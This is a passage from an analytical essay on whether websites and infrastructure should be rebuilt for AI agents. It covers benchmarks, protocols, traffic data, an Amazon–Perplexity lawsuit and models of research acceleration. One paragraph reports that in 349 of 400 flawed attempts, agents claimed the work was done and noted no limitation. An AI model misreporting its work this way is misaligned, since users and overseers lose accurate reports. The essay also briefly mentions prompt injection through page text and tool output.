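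Journalists drew different conclusions from the progress. *The Agentic Web Is Here* (Corky, 2026), a post on a news forum, quotes the judgement of a long *MIT Technology Review* article from November 2026 that agents are close to navigating the human web as readily as people do. The article appeared in Spanish as *La web agéntica ya está aquí* (Huckins, 2026). The post also quotes Mollick as saying that "the AI agents just were able to cross the bridge already". According to ClawBeat's summary, however, Xing Han Lù and Siva Reddy, who co-wrote *Build the web for agents*, still favoured separate interfaces because pages made for people are so complex. In September, *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026) had reported that agents were still poor at browsing by themselves. It appeared on the day OpenAI launched Astra, so the research almost certainly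 tested earlier models.

Judgments about whether websites need redesigning for agents date quickly. Zecchini, who began testing agents on websites in November 2025, warns in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (2026) that a task that failed in December may succeed now, while a new model may fail in a new way. A site owner who adds a workaround for one model's weakness may still be maintaining it long after the weakness has gone.

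### Why agents still use browsers

Agents have kept using browsers, as one would expect if they can manage with human-facing interfaces. Every major AI platform now provides a web browser or a way to interact with one, according to *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), a discussion paper from the web's main standards body. Le Hegaret recalls that a year earlier "the common bet" was that agents would bypass browsers in favour of APIs and MCP servers. Le Hegaret thinks it unlikely that there will ever be as many MCP servers as websites.

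The paper attributes this to problems that browsers have already solved:

- A browser isolates a page's code from the rest of the computer.
- It handles logins, and can keep a person's separate identities apart.
- Links and addresses let users discover services, and secure connections show which site they have reached.
- The user can see the page and take over, which Le Hegaret considers the most important reason.

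A service that replaced its website with functions would need to rebuild all of this. The W3C has a stake in browsers surviving, since they implement most of its standards, but this list is easy to check. Most of the items don't depend on how capable the model is, so they would favour browsers even if agents were bad at clicking.

Le Hegaret accepts that ordinary HTML wastes tokens and leads to errors, and that agents would benefit from explicit descriptions alongside it. WebMCP, which puts functions inside an open page, fits this view better than a separate server does.

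The paper also cites June 2026 figures from the security company HUMAN on which products generate agent traffic. Perplexity's Comet browser accounted for 47.6 percent, Claude for 20.8 percent, OpenAI's Atlas browser for 16.5 percent and ChatGPT Agent for 7 percent. About 79 percent of agent visits were to product and search pages, and only 2.3 percent were to checkout and payment pages. This may mean that agents use browsers mainly to look things up, although people also view many more products than they buy.

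OpenAI's retirement of Atlas is weak evidence that agents are leaving the browser, because a company can close its own browser and still offer an agent that works in other companies' browsers. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI promotes Astra as such an agent, meant to move through websites and desktop programs much as a person does, so that developers don't have to build an API integration for each one.

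### What a second interface still saves

An agent that can use a human-facing interface may still work better without it. Artificial Analysis repeated its office tasks with code tools in place of the browser, which let the models read and change the files directly. The best models scored only 2 to 3 points higher, but an attempt with Terra cost $0.087 instead of $0.17, and one with Opus cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. On longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files per task, the code tools cut Terra's cost by about 80 percent.

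On these tasks, the best models have almost closed the gap in success, but a large gap in cost remains. As models get cheaper, the saving in dollars will shrink even if the ratio between the costs stays the same. If a company spends $50,000 on functions that save as much as code did for Opus, or $1.96 per attempt, it recovers the money after about 25,500 attempts. If token prices fall to a tenth of what they are now, it needs 255,000. At Terra's present saving of about 8 cents per attempt, it needs roughly 600,000. A busy airline might reach that number quickly, but a small hotel never would. Programs could already read Office files, so Microsoft did not have to build anything for the test.

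Reliability is another problem. Values misread from the screen caused between 48 and 100 percent of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely. An agent that receives a number as text can't mistake a 3 for an 8. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no limitation. Repeating a task only partly helps, because for four models, 29 to 54 percent of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong every time.

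Human-facing pages also change without warning. Salkever writes that operating a page from the outside works remarkably well until a button moves or a label changes. A strong model will usually find the new button, but it may again have to work out rules that are already in the site's code, such as which fares can be combined. Published functions can change too, but their developers normally expect other programs to depend on them. Salkever was writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, the home of MCP, so this is an advocate's account.

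Functions may even help with long tasks, by reducing the number of calls an agent has to make. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on *OSWorld 2.0*. Better models can make each call more reliable, but an agent that needed only, say, 50 calls would also have less to remember and more room in its context for the user's instructions. Nobody has yet tested whether this would reduce the forgetting that *OSWorld 2.0* found.

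Safety depends on what the interface permits. An agent that uses a person's logged-in browser can often do anything the person can, whereas a function can allow one action and block the rest. A new interface doesn't eliminate the risk of prompt injection, though. Le Hegaret points out that malicious instructions can arrive in ordinary text on a page, in a document or in a tool's response.

### Substitutes and complements

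Whether better models make a redesign unnecessary depends on what the redesign is for. Changes that make up for what a weak model can't do matter less as models improve, while changes that complement a model's abilities stay useful or become more so.

Testing the same change with a weaker and a stronger model can show whether better models will make it less useful. In the tests described earlier, a better search index helped GPT-4.1 far more than GPT-5, and choosing the right functions in advance helped GPT-5-mini far more than GPT-5, because these changes partly substituted for skill at searching. Faster tools, by contrast, save a larger share of the total time when the model itself is fast.

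Most layers contain both kinds of change:

| Layer | Mainly substitutes for capability | Mainly complements it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Text explaining the page; functions for awkward menus and calendars | Functions that replace long sequences of clicks; facts that the page omits |
| Search | Rewriting queries; choosing which results the model should read | Faster responses; access to more of the ranking |
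| Databases | Hints about which column to use | Branches for trying out changes; work shared between queries |
| Operating systems | Descriptions of poorly labelled buttons | Quick-starting sandboxes; memory limits for each tool call |
| Chips | None | Faster memory, networks and processors |

The division isn't fixed, because a change can have several benefits. A date-picking function may let a weak model finish a booking it would otherwise abandon. For a strong model, the same function saves only a few screenshots, but that saving could still be worthwhile on a site with millions of bookings.

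Premise 2 therefore holds for some layers and fails for others. It is weakest for web pages, where its supporters first made the case and where models have improved most, and strongest for chips, sandboxes and databases. A better model can avoid some unnecessary tests, but the necessary ones still take just as long to run. Better models can't solve the problem of permissions either, because even an agent that reads a payment page perfectly can't learn from it whether the traveller has agreed to spend the money.

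## Who has reason to rebuild, and how fast it spreads

A redesign that would help even the strongest models still needs someone to pay for it. Premise 3 is that enough owners of services will do so, and the first part of Premise 4 is that agents will then spread faster through the economy. The technology alone doesn't guarantee either, because the owners have businesses to protect and their customers would have to change their habits.

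### Factories and electric motors

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, because almost every industry can use it but each has to work out how. The benefits of such technologies tend to come late, after businesses have adapted their buildings, skills and routines. The best-known account of the delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David, who wanted to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little.

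The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only in the early 1920s, about forty years after the first stations, and productivity growth in manufacturing then rose sharply. The economist Paul David attributed about half of that acceleration to the motors.

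A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and this saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter factories on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this often required a new building, and an owner whose steam plant still worked had little reason to scrap it.

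An agent that clicks through a page designed for people is a bit like the large motor turning the old shafts. The comparison is not a reason to expect a forty-year delay, since a company can add functions to a website in weeks, and AI can do some of the work. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* (Jesus and Morrison) describes a Cloudflare tool that checks a site for agent standards and, for each one missing, writes a prompt that the owner can give to a coding agent. Changing how a company approves purchases or checks its accounts is harder to automate, and is probably closer to rebuilding the factory.

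### Sites and agents wait for each other

The owner of a website pays for a second interface, but much of the saving goes to someone else. If a hotel chain adds booking functions for AI systems, the guest or the AI company saves on tokens. The chain gains only if the functions bring it bookings it would otherwise have missed.

That depends on how many agents can call the functions. Suppose the chain gets a million agent visits a year, earns an extra five cents on each visit that uses its functions, and spends $20,000 a year maintaining them. It breaks even if 40 percent of visits use the functions. If only 10 percent do, it takes in $5,000 and loses $15,000 overall. For an agent's developer, supporting a standard is worth little while few sites offer it. Both can sensibly wait for the other, as publishers and developers did with the Semantic Web.

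Something similar has happened with Markdown. Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding categories such as ad servers, and found that 3.9 percent returned a Markdown version of a page on request. Jesus and Morrison report that only three of the seven agents tested in February 2026 requested Markdown by default.

Websites also began trying WebMCP before agents supported it. Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) lists nine brands experimenting with it, including Expedia, Booking.com and Target, while support in Gemini in Chrome was still to come. Google's notice of the trial, *Intent to Experiment*, acknowledges the usual risk that other browser makers won't adopt it.

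A large company can end the waiting by moving first and accepting a temporary loss. Google can put WebMCP in Chrome before many sites use it, and OpenAI can make ChatGPT call MCP servers. An intermediary can also make the change for many sites at once. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20 percent of the web, so it can reach far more sites with a Markdown setting in its control panel than any one publisher could.

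### Who gains and who loses

Companies that sell software through APIs have the simplest reason to rebuild, because they charge for use and a request from an agent earns them as much as one from a person's program. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that agents send 70 percent of the commands for accessing data through the API of Stripe, a payments company. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, lists eight companies that have released command-line tools for agents, including Stripe, Visa and DoorDash. Yang argues that every business owner will want to be able to serve a completely new group of customers.

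Shops also earn money when an agent buys something, but they may lose income that depends on a person browsing. Many sell advertising beside their search results and suggest extra items before checkout. An agent told to find the cheapest suitable kettle can ignore both. A small shop without advertising loses little by serving agents, but a marketplace with a large advertising business and its own shopping assistant could lose a lot, even if its sales rise.

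Publishers have the weakest incentive to rebuild. Search engines copied their pages but sent them visitors in return, and Le Hegaret says AI systems offer no systematic equivalent. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that some heavily crawled categories of site lost up to 40 percent of their human traffic in less than a year. That is the worst case on Cloudflare's network, and it doesn't by itself show that AI caused the loss. But unless somebody pays, a publisher that depends on page views for income has good reason not to make its articles easier for agents to read.

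AI companies would like every service to be cheap and easy for their agents to use. But their agents can now operate ordinary web pages without the owners' cooperation, so the companies have less reason to help pay for a second interface for agents. They also save on tokens if someone else builds one.

Google sells ads beside search results, makes the most popular browser and develops its own agents. Weiss and colleagues say that Google sends sites about 88 percent of their referral traffic (visitors who follow a link from another service). It uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a publisher can't easily refuse the AI use without disappearing from search. Cloudflare, which makes this complaint, is a competitor of sorts because it sells publishers tools for controlling crawlers.

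### Blocking and payment per request

Site owners who don't want agents can try to block them. Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers by default on new domains since 2025. According to FutureCIO (2026), it later announced that, from September 15, 2026, its default policy for new customers would treat search, agent use and training separately. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that the blocking rate for agent traffic rose from 8.9 percent in May 2026 to 21 percent in June. One month's increase may not last, and HUMAN sells the software that does the blocking.

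Blocking also lets publishers sell access to their content. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but say that most licensing is still negotiated case by case and is unlikely to fully replace the lost income. Small sites have little chance of negotiating such a deal.

Payment per request is meant for sites like that. One scheme, x402, revives 402 "Payment Required", a status code that web servers have had since 1997 but rarely used. When an agent requests a page, the server replies with this code and a machine-readable price. The agent pays from a wallet, within a budget its user has set, and repeats the request, and the server returns the page. Galilee and colleagues suggest that a recipe site that never made a profit from ads could make one by charging a fraction of a cent per request.

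It is hard to say whether charging agents would make up for lost ad revenue. Suppose a recipe site earns one cent in ads per human page view and charges agents a fifth of a cent per request. Five paid requests would then replace the revenue from one lost view. Agents may already request pages that often, but they would probably make fewer requests if they had to pay. Galilee and colleagues say that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that haven't changed. A paying customer would soon store a copy instead. An agent can also get a free recipe elsewhere, so a recipe site is in a weaker position than a newspaper with exclusive reporting.

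Google, the biggest buyer, may not use such a protocol. Rijo (2026) mentions in *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* that Google has started paying publishers per AI use. If Google pays enough, publishers that now block AI systems would have a reason to make their pages easier for machines to read.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In the dispute in Rijo's headline, Amazon tried to keep an AI agent out of its store. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser, whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud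 and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On March 9, 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, whatever the customer had agreed to, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Perplexity appealed, arguing that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

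The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction on August 4, holding that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers when the assistant shops. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to address how the hacking law applies to agents. Amazon tried again to block Perplexity, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

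The ruling removed the temporary ban but didn't decide the lawsuit. Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited their decision to the facts before them and set no general rules for AI agents. Amazon could still win on other grounds, or another court could disagree.

For now, the decision helps agents that use human-facing pages, because a shop will find it harder to treat them as hackers. AI companies therefore have less need to negotiate for a second interface. But the decision could also give shops more reason to build one. A shop that can't keep agents out may prefer them to use functions it designed, so that it can at least decide what they see.

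### How much traffic comes from agents?

Owners deciding whether to rebuild would like to know how many agents visit their sites, but published figures vary widely. Le Hegaret gathered several for the W3C in October 2026 and warned that they come from security companies that each measure their own network. The table also includes some figures that Osmonbekov reports.

| Measured by | What it counts | Share | Growth |
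|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | All bots, among requests for web pages, June 2026 | 57.5% | |
| Cloudflare | AI agents, daily requests | | More than 1,700% in the year to September 2026 |
| DataDome | All AI traffic, among all requests, June 2026 | 1.7% | 82% in a year |
| HUMAN Security | AI agents that click and fill in forms | | 7,851% in a year |
| Ruishu, in China | AI agents, early 2025 to mid-2026 | 8–12% | From below 1% |

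Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Cloudflare's 57.5 percent includes every kind of bot, such as search crawlers, and most bots aren't agents. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* explains that the figure covers requests for HTML pages and leaves out video, mobile apps and games.

This choice makes a large difference. Suppose bots request 57 pages and people request 43. If people's browsers also fetch 50 images, scripts and other files per page, and the bots fetch none, people make 2,193 requests and bots make 57. The bots' share is 57 percent of page requests but only 2.5 percent of all requests. DataDome's 1.7 percent is therefore compatible with Cloudflare's much larger figure.

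The growth rates differ for similar reasons. By HUMAN's figure, agent traffic became almost 80 times as large, but *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) adds that it remained a tiny percentage of the total. DataDome's 82 percent covers all AI traffic, including crawlers that gather training data. These crawlers make up about two thirds of AI traffic on HUMAN's network, and their number has grown more slowly.

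Each company also sees different websites. According to *The AI Traffic Report* (2026), DataDome's data come from a little over 400 large businesses, and Le Hegaret notes that most of the figures underrepresent Asia and the Pacific. All the companies also have trouble recognising agents. DataDome's *Agentic Threats and Industry Trends Defining 2026 So Far* (2026) says 80 percent of agents don't properly identify themselves. The counts may be too low because an agent in an ordinary browser can pass for a person, or too high because fakes can call themselves ChatGPT.

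The figures all show agent traffic growing fast. But a hotel or newspaper can't use them to work out how many of its visitors are agents, and its own records may not be much better.

### What agents do at the checkout

HUMAN reported that 2.3 percent of agents' page visits in June 2026 were to checkout or payment pages. One purchase can take many page visits, so this figure doesn't show that agents rarely buy anything. If an agent opens two checkout or payment pages per purchase, 2.3 percent works out to one purchase for every 87 page visits.

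The average also includes sites with nothing to buy. Media sites received 41.3 percent of the visits, while shops and travel sites received 57.3 percent. If all the checkout pages were on shops and travel sites, they made up about 4 percent of visits to those sites. Without the same figure for people, we cannot tell whether agents buy less often than human visitors.

Some purchases don't appear in the figure. An agent might fill the cart and leave the payment to its user, or order through a function without opening a checkout page. HUMAN's interpretation, that people use agents mostly for research, fits the data but doesn't explain why. Awkward payment forms could be stopping agents from buying, or users could be unwilling to trust an agent with a credit card, which a better form wouldn't change.

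By July the share had risen to 2.6 percent, and visits to login pages from 5.3 to 7 percent. HUMAN Security takes this as a sign that more people are willing to connect agents to their accounts, but it would take several more months of data to be confident of that.

### How many sites offer a second interface?

Many sites have added an llms.txt file, but few of those files get any requests. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) checked 137,210 domains that use tools from Ahrefs, a marketing software company. About 28 percent had the file, and 97 percent of those files received no requests in May 2026. Named AI tools sent only 19.5 percent of the requests to the remaining files. Coding agents were among the more frequent readers, which fits the file's original use for software documentation.

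Ahrefs' customers pay unusual attention to how machines read their sites, so 28 percent is probably too high for the whole web. Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) confirmed the file on 9.3 percent of the 1,000 most popular domains, but was inconclusive for nearly half. Common Crawl cites an estimate that under 0.005 percent of all websites have the file.

Site owners seem to have added llms.txt because it takes almost no effort and might help. According to Linehan, no major AI platform has committed to reading it, and website builders such as Wix now generate it automatically. Google's search guide says the file isn't needed, but a test in Chrome checks for it. John Mueller of Google called it a "temporary crutch" for coding tools.

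MCP servers have spread more slowly among large companies but get much more use. Bloomberry (2026) found 425 company-run servers in August 2025 and 1,412 in February 2026. Half of the companies had no public API, so MCP may have opened some services that outside programs couldn't use before. *MCP Registry Census* (2026) counted 25,423 distinct servers on August 28 in the official registry, which anyone can publish to.

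Being in the registry doesn't mean a server works or that anyone maintains it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, contacted a random sample of 1,000 servers in October and again in November. They couldn't reach 40 of them in October and 119 in November. MCP had a major revision in July. Among the servers whose version they could identify, 80 percent still offered only the old version in October and 73 percent in November. Of the 422 such servers they could check both times, 27 had added the new version, 16 of them on one domain. The old version still works, so most owners are in no hurry to add the new one.

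Use of MCP has grown quickly despite this. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) says ChatGPT made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January. The foundation promotes MCP, and it gives no starting number, so the August total could still be small. But Resend, a single email service, passed a million calls a month. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that companies use MCP more internally than in public, and no registry counts their private servers.

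MCP probably did better than llms.txt because AI companies built it into their products, so a company that offered an MCP server could expect some calls. Sites that published an llms.txt file had no assurance that any AI system would read it.

The data on WebMCP are the thinnest. freeCodeCamp's *A Developer's Guide to WebMCP* (2026) describes a May 2026 scan of 111,076 leading sites that found none using it. The scan looked only for a particular header, so it could have missed sites that register functions with a script. LLMBase's *Agent Standards* (2026), which republishes Cloudflare's counts, shows 2,853 domains with WebMCP in data labelled October 12. It doesn't give the number of domains scanned, but if robots.txt files, which tell crawlers where they may go, were as common as in April, about 2.5 percent of them had WebMCP.

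That would be fast growth for a trial. But agents might still make few calls to the 2,853 sites with functions, just as they made little use of llms.txt. Google planned to measure how often agents use the functions, which would be better evidence than the number of sites.

### Older methods that owners neglected

Kin Lane, who writes the blog API Evangelist, disputes the idea that the web was never meant for agents. His *The Web and APIs Weren't Built for Autonomous Agents* (2025) responds to Yang and colleagues' paper on the agentic web. He points out that the web's basic protocol has long let a program identify itself and choose the format it receives. Developers also designed "hypermedia" APIs, in which each reply links to the possible next actions, so a program can navigate the API without a person reading the manual first.

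Lane spent years trying to persuade companies to use these methods. They generally preferred to have developers connect services by hand, which was quicker and cheaper. Some told him they had no time to learn. He thinks companies could have automated much more of the web but chose not to, and that people who ignore this will be disappointed by agents in the next couple of years.

This is a good objection to Premise 3, because it shows that owners can neglect a useful method for decades. But a company that built a hypermedia API in 2012 was preparing for programs that mostly didn't exist, whereas agents are now in use and many have a customer waiting for the result.

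Frank Elavsky makes a related criticism on behalf of disabled people, in a Tech Policy Press article that Holwerda (2026) quotes in *The web is being made accessible for AI, not people*. Blind people who use screen readers have asked for clear, structured text for decades, mostly without success. Accessibility guidelines have required it for just as long, yet a 2026 study found accessibility flaws on more than 95 percent of the top million pages. Developers now offer almost exactly this kind of text to AI systems. Elavsky's example is Svelte, a tool for building websites, whose documentation has a plain-text version for AI systems.

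This is unfair, and it also suggests that owners have rarely changed a page just because the change would help some of its visitors. They may make changes for agents that they didn't make for blind people, because they expect to profit from agents. Disabled people will benefit only if those changes also improve the page they use. Clearer labels and structure could help both groups, but a function built for agents does nothing for someone using a screen reader. Owners may well prefer to build something separate for agents, since it can take much less work, as the text file did in Gao's tests.

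### Two forecasts of diffusion

Yang at PitchBook expects a self-reinforcing cycle in which companies release tools for agents, agents can then do more work, more people use them, and more companies build tools. If Yang is right, redesigning infrastructure removes one of the main obstacles to the spread of agents. PitchBook estimates that agents now do only about 1 percent of the roughly $20 trillion of work they could plausibly take over, and Yang attributes part of the gap to unsolved problems of payment and liability.

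In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, an insurer could give AI agents perfect access to its claims system and still take years to decide which claims they may settle and who is responsible for their mistakes.

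The forecasts lead to different observations:

| What to watch | If interfaces are a main brake | If organisations are the main brake |
|---|---|---|
| A business program gains functions for agents | Its customers hand over much more work within months | Calls rise, but most customers' staffing and output change slowly |
| Two firms use the same program | They gain similar amounts | The firm that reorganises its work gains far more |
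| Differences between industries | Those with the best interfaces adopt first | Those with few approvals and little liability adopt first |
| New and old firms | Both benefit soon after the interface arrives | New firms pull ahead because they have fewer routines to change |

A fair test would compare similar companies before and after their software gained functions for agents. Economists could do this with ordinary business data, because software makers release such functions at different times. They would have to measure finished work, since calls to these functions can increase without anyone getting more done.

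The evidence so far partly supports both forecasts. The growth in MCP calls shows that people use a new connection when a popular product offers it, as Yang would expect. Programming fits the other forecast better. Programmers have had text-based tools that suit agents for years, yet the engineers in the report that Lin and colleagues cite could fully delegate at most a fifth of their tasks. Doubts about the models' reliability may explain some of that, so it isn't clear evidence that organisations are slow to adapt.

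The history of electrification suggests that both could be right at different times. Factory owners needed small motors before they could rearrange the floor, but they still had to change the layout once they had them. Better interfaces may help people adopt agents faster for purchases, searches and other tasks that one person can hand over. For work that passes through several departments, Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that the organisation will take longer to change than the software.

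## Whether the redesign speeds the way to superintelligence

Slow organisations can delay the economic effects of AI without delaying AI itself, because a few companies build the most capable models and can change their own tools quickly. The second half of Premise 4, that redesigned infrastructure makes AI more capable sooner, therefore needs a separate test. It could be true in four ways:

1. **AI research.** Faster tools, experiments and chips let each generation of models help build the next one sooner.
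2. **Learning from use.** Services that agents can operate give models real tasks to practise on, and show whether they succeeded.
3. **Collective systems.** Many connected agents achieve what no single model can.
4. **Overhang.** Models have abilities that go unused until some missing complement arrives, and new infrastructure releases them.

### Research labour and experiments

A lab that could run a million AI researchers would still have to train models to find out which of their ideas work. Economists represent this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula for the output that a set of inputs will give:

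Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Y is the pace of research, L is the amount of AI research labour, and K is experiment throughput, the number of experiments a lab can complete in a given time. The weight a sets how much labour counts, and r describes how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose L, K and Y all equal 1 today. If r is −1 and a is 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2LK/(L + K).

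| Labour (L) | Experiments (K) | Pace of research (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

However much labour the lab adds, Y cannot exceed 2K. Infrastructure can raise that limit by raising K, and the gain is larger when labour is more plentiful. Doubling K makes research 33 percent faster with today's labour and 83 percent faster with ten times as much.

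Most of the redesigns in the earlier sections barely affect K. Suppose an experiment trains a model for ten hours and loses another hour to starting sandboxes and running tests. If the chips sit idle for that hour, removing the delay lets the lab run 10 percent more experiments. If the lab already gives the chips other work during that hour, K doesn't change. But for a five-minute experiment with five minutes of delay, removing the delay could double K. Better tools therefore help most when a lab learns from many small experiments, while faster chips help with experiments of any size.

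### The dispute over r

The ceiling rises steeply as r approaches zero and disappears at zero. With a at 0.5 and K fixed, unlimited labour makes research at most twice as fast when r is −1, about 6 times as fast when it is −0.4, 32 times when it is −0.2 and 1,024 times when it is −0.1.

Nobody has a good estimate of r for AI research. The research group Epoch AI used a figure of about −0.4 from American manufacturing as an example, and argued that a value like this would soon end any acceleration driven by software alone. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that r is more likely to be between −0.2 and 0.

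Some of its reasons concern the manufacturing studies, in which the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by a factor of about two, whereas AI could increase research labour by several orders of magnitude. These studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Other reasons concern AI research itself, where researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability.

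A sceptic can answer that small experiments often mislead, so progress depends on how many experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. Forethought replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show that the number could stay fixed while labour grew a thousandfold without holding back progress.

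Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the matter with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If labs respond to such a change by using much more computing per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The first version of the model, which used raw computing, gave an r of about 0.6, which means there is no ceiling. The second version instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models. The cost of each such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate was close to that for perfect complements, where extra labour alone adds nothing.

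The two versions therefore cover almost the whole range of the dispute. Both rely on 27 observations and assume that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate suggesting that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

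Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more. Labs could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Faster research brings superintelligence nearer, and it could have a much larger effect if it set off an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes a larger one possible. Automating research would not necessarily cause an explosion, because new ideas get harder to find. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 percent that, once AI systems fully automate AI research, software improvements will compress more than three years of progress into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into that time at about 20 percent.

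Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show that removing the hard ceiling would not guarantee self-sustaining progress. Progress can sustain itself if doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Their central estimate from data on OpenAI is close to that threshold, but they estimate that experiments account for about two thirds of research spending. If r is zero and the number of experiments stays fixed, labour contributes only the remaining third of the effect, and the return falls well below the threshold.

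In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulations, with chips and human researchers held constant. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research that AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 percent of simulations.

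Better infrastructure can raise efficiency, for example by halving the tokens an agent needs for each research task. Tadepalli's formula for efficiency is c × A^η, where A is the level of AI technology and η is the rate at which efficiency grows as AI improves. A one-off redesign raises c, but the condition for an explosion depends on η. The redesign would therefore make research faster without making a fading acceleration self-sustaining. For the acceleration to sustain itself, AI would have to keep finding better tools, chips or schedules as it advanced. The model also omits the computing that experiments need, so a low r could prevent an explosion in some of the 49 percent.

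Cunningham and colleagues compare the feedback with actual progress, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, or about 9 percent more productive per point. To reach the 15 percent threshold, research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

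Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they think the gain per point is rising. Awkward tools could be one reason that gain isn't higher. If agents spend much of their time waiting for sandboxes, a smarter model adds less to a lab's output. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between 9 and 15 percent this explains.

### AI-designed chips

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe software as one of several feedback loops in AI development. Chip design could be another, since better chips let a lab run more experiments.

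Nvidia already uses AI for part of its chip design. Whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to adapt a library of up to 3,000 standard cells, small circuits that engineers reuse as building blocks. Dally said at the March 2026 conference that this used to take eight people about ten months. A program called NVCell, which learns by trial and error, now does it and produces better designs than people did, according to Computer Weekly. Dally also described ChipNeMo, a language model trained on Nvidia's design documents. It answers junior engineers' questions and sends bug reports to the right designers. He thought a system that could design an entire GPU on request was still a long way off.

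NVCell is good evidence that AI can take over a slow, well-defined step in chip design. But Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, argues that speeding up one step doesn't shorten the whole project proportionately. Engineers still have to verify the design, have it manufactured and test the result. By Amdahl's law, if writing the design took 20 percent of the total time, doing it 20 times as fast would make the project only 1.23 times faster. Manufacturing a wafer, the disc of silicon that holds many chips, took about 12 weeks on average in 2021, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to an industry association.

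In Wang's central scenario, AI makes design four times faster and verification twice as fast, which makes a project that runs through to a tested chip about 1.5 times faster. The first two figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. AI might save more time by preventing failures. In a 2024 survey of chip projects, only 14 percent reported that the first version worked, and each new version means waiting again for the factory to make it.

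The chip loop is therefore much slower than the software loop. An agent can test a new training method overnight, but a better cell library helps a lab only after Nvidia has designed, manufactured and installed a new generation of chips.

### Learning from use

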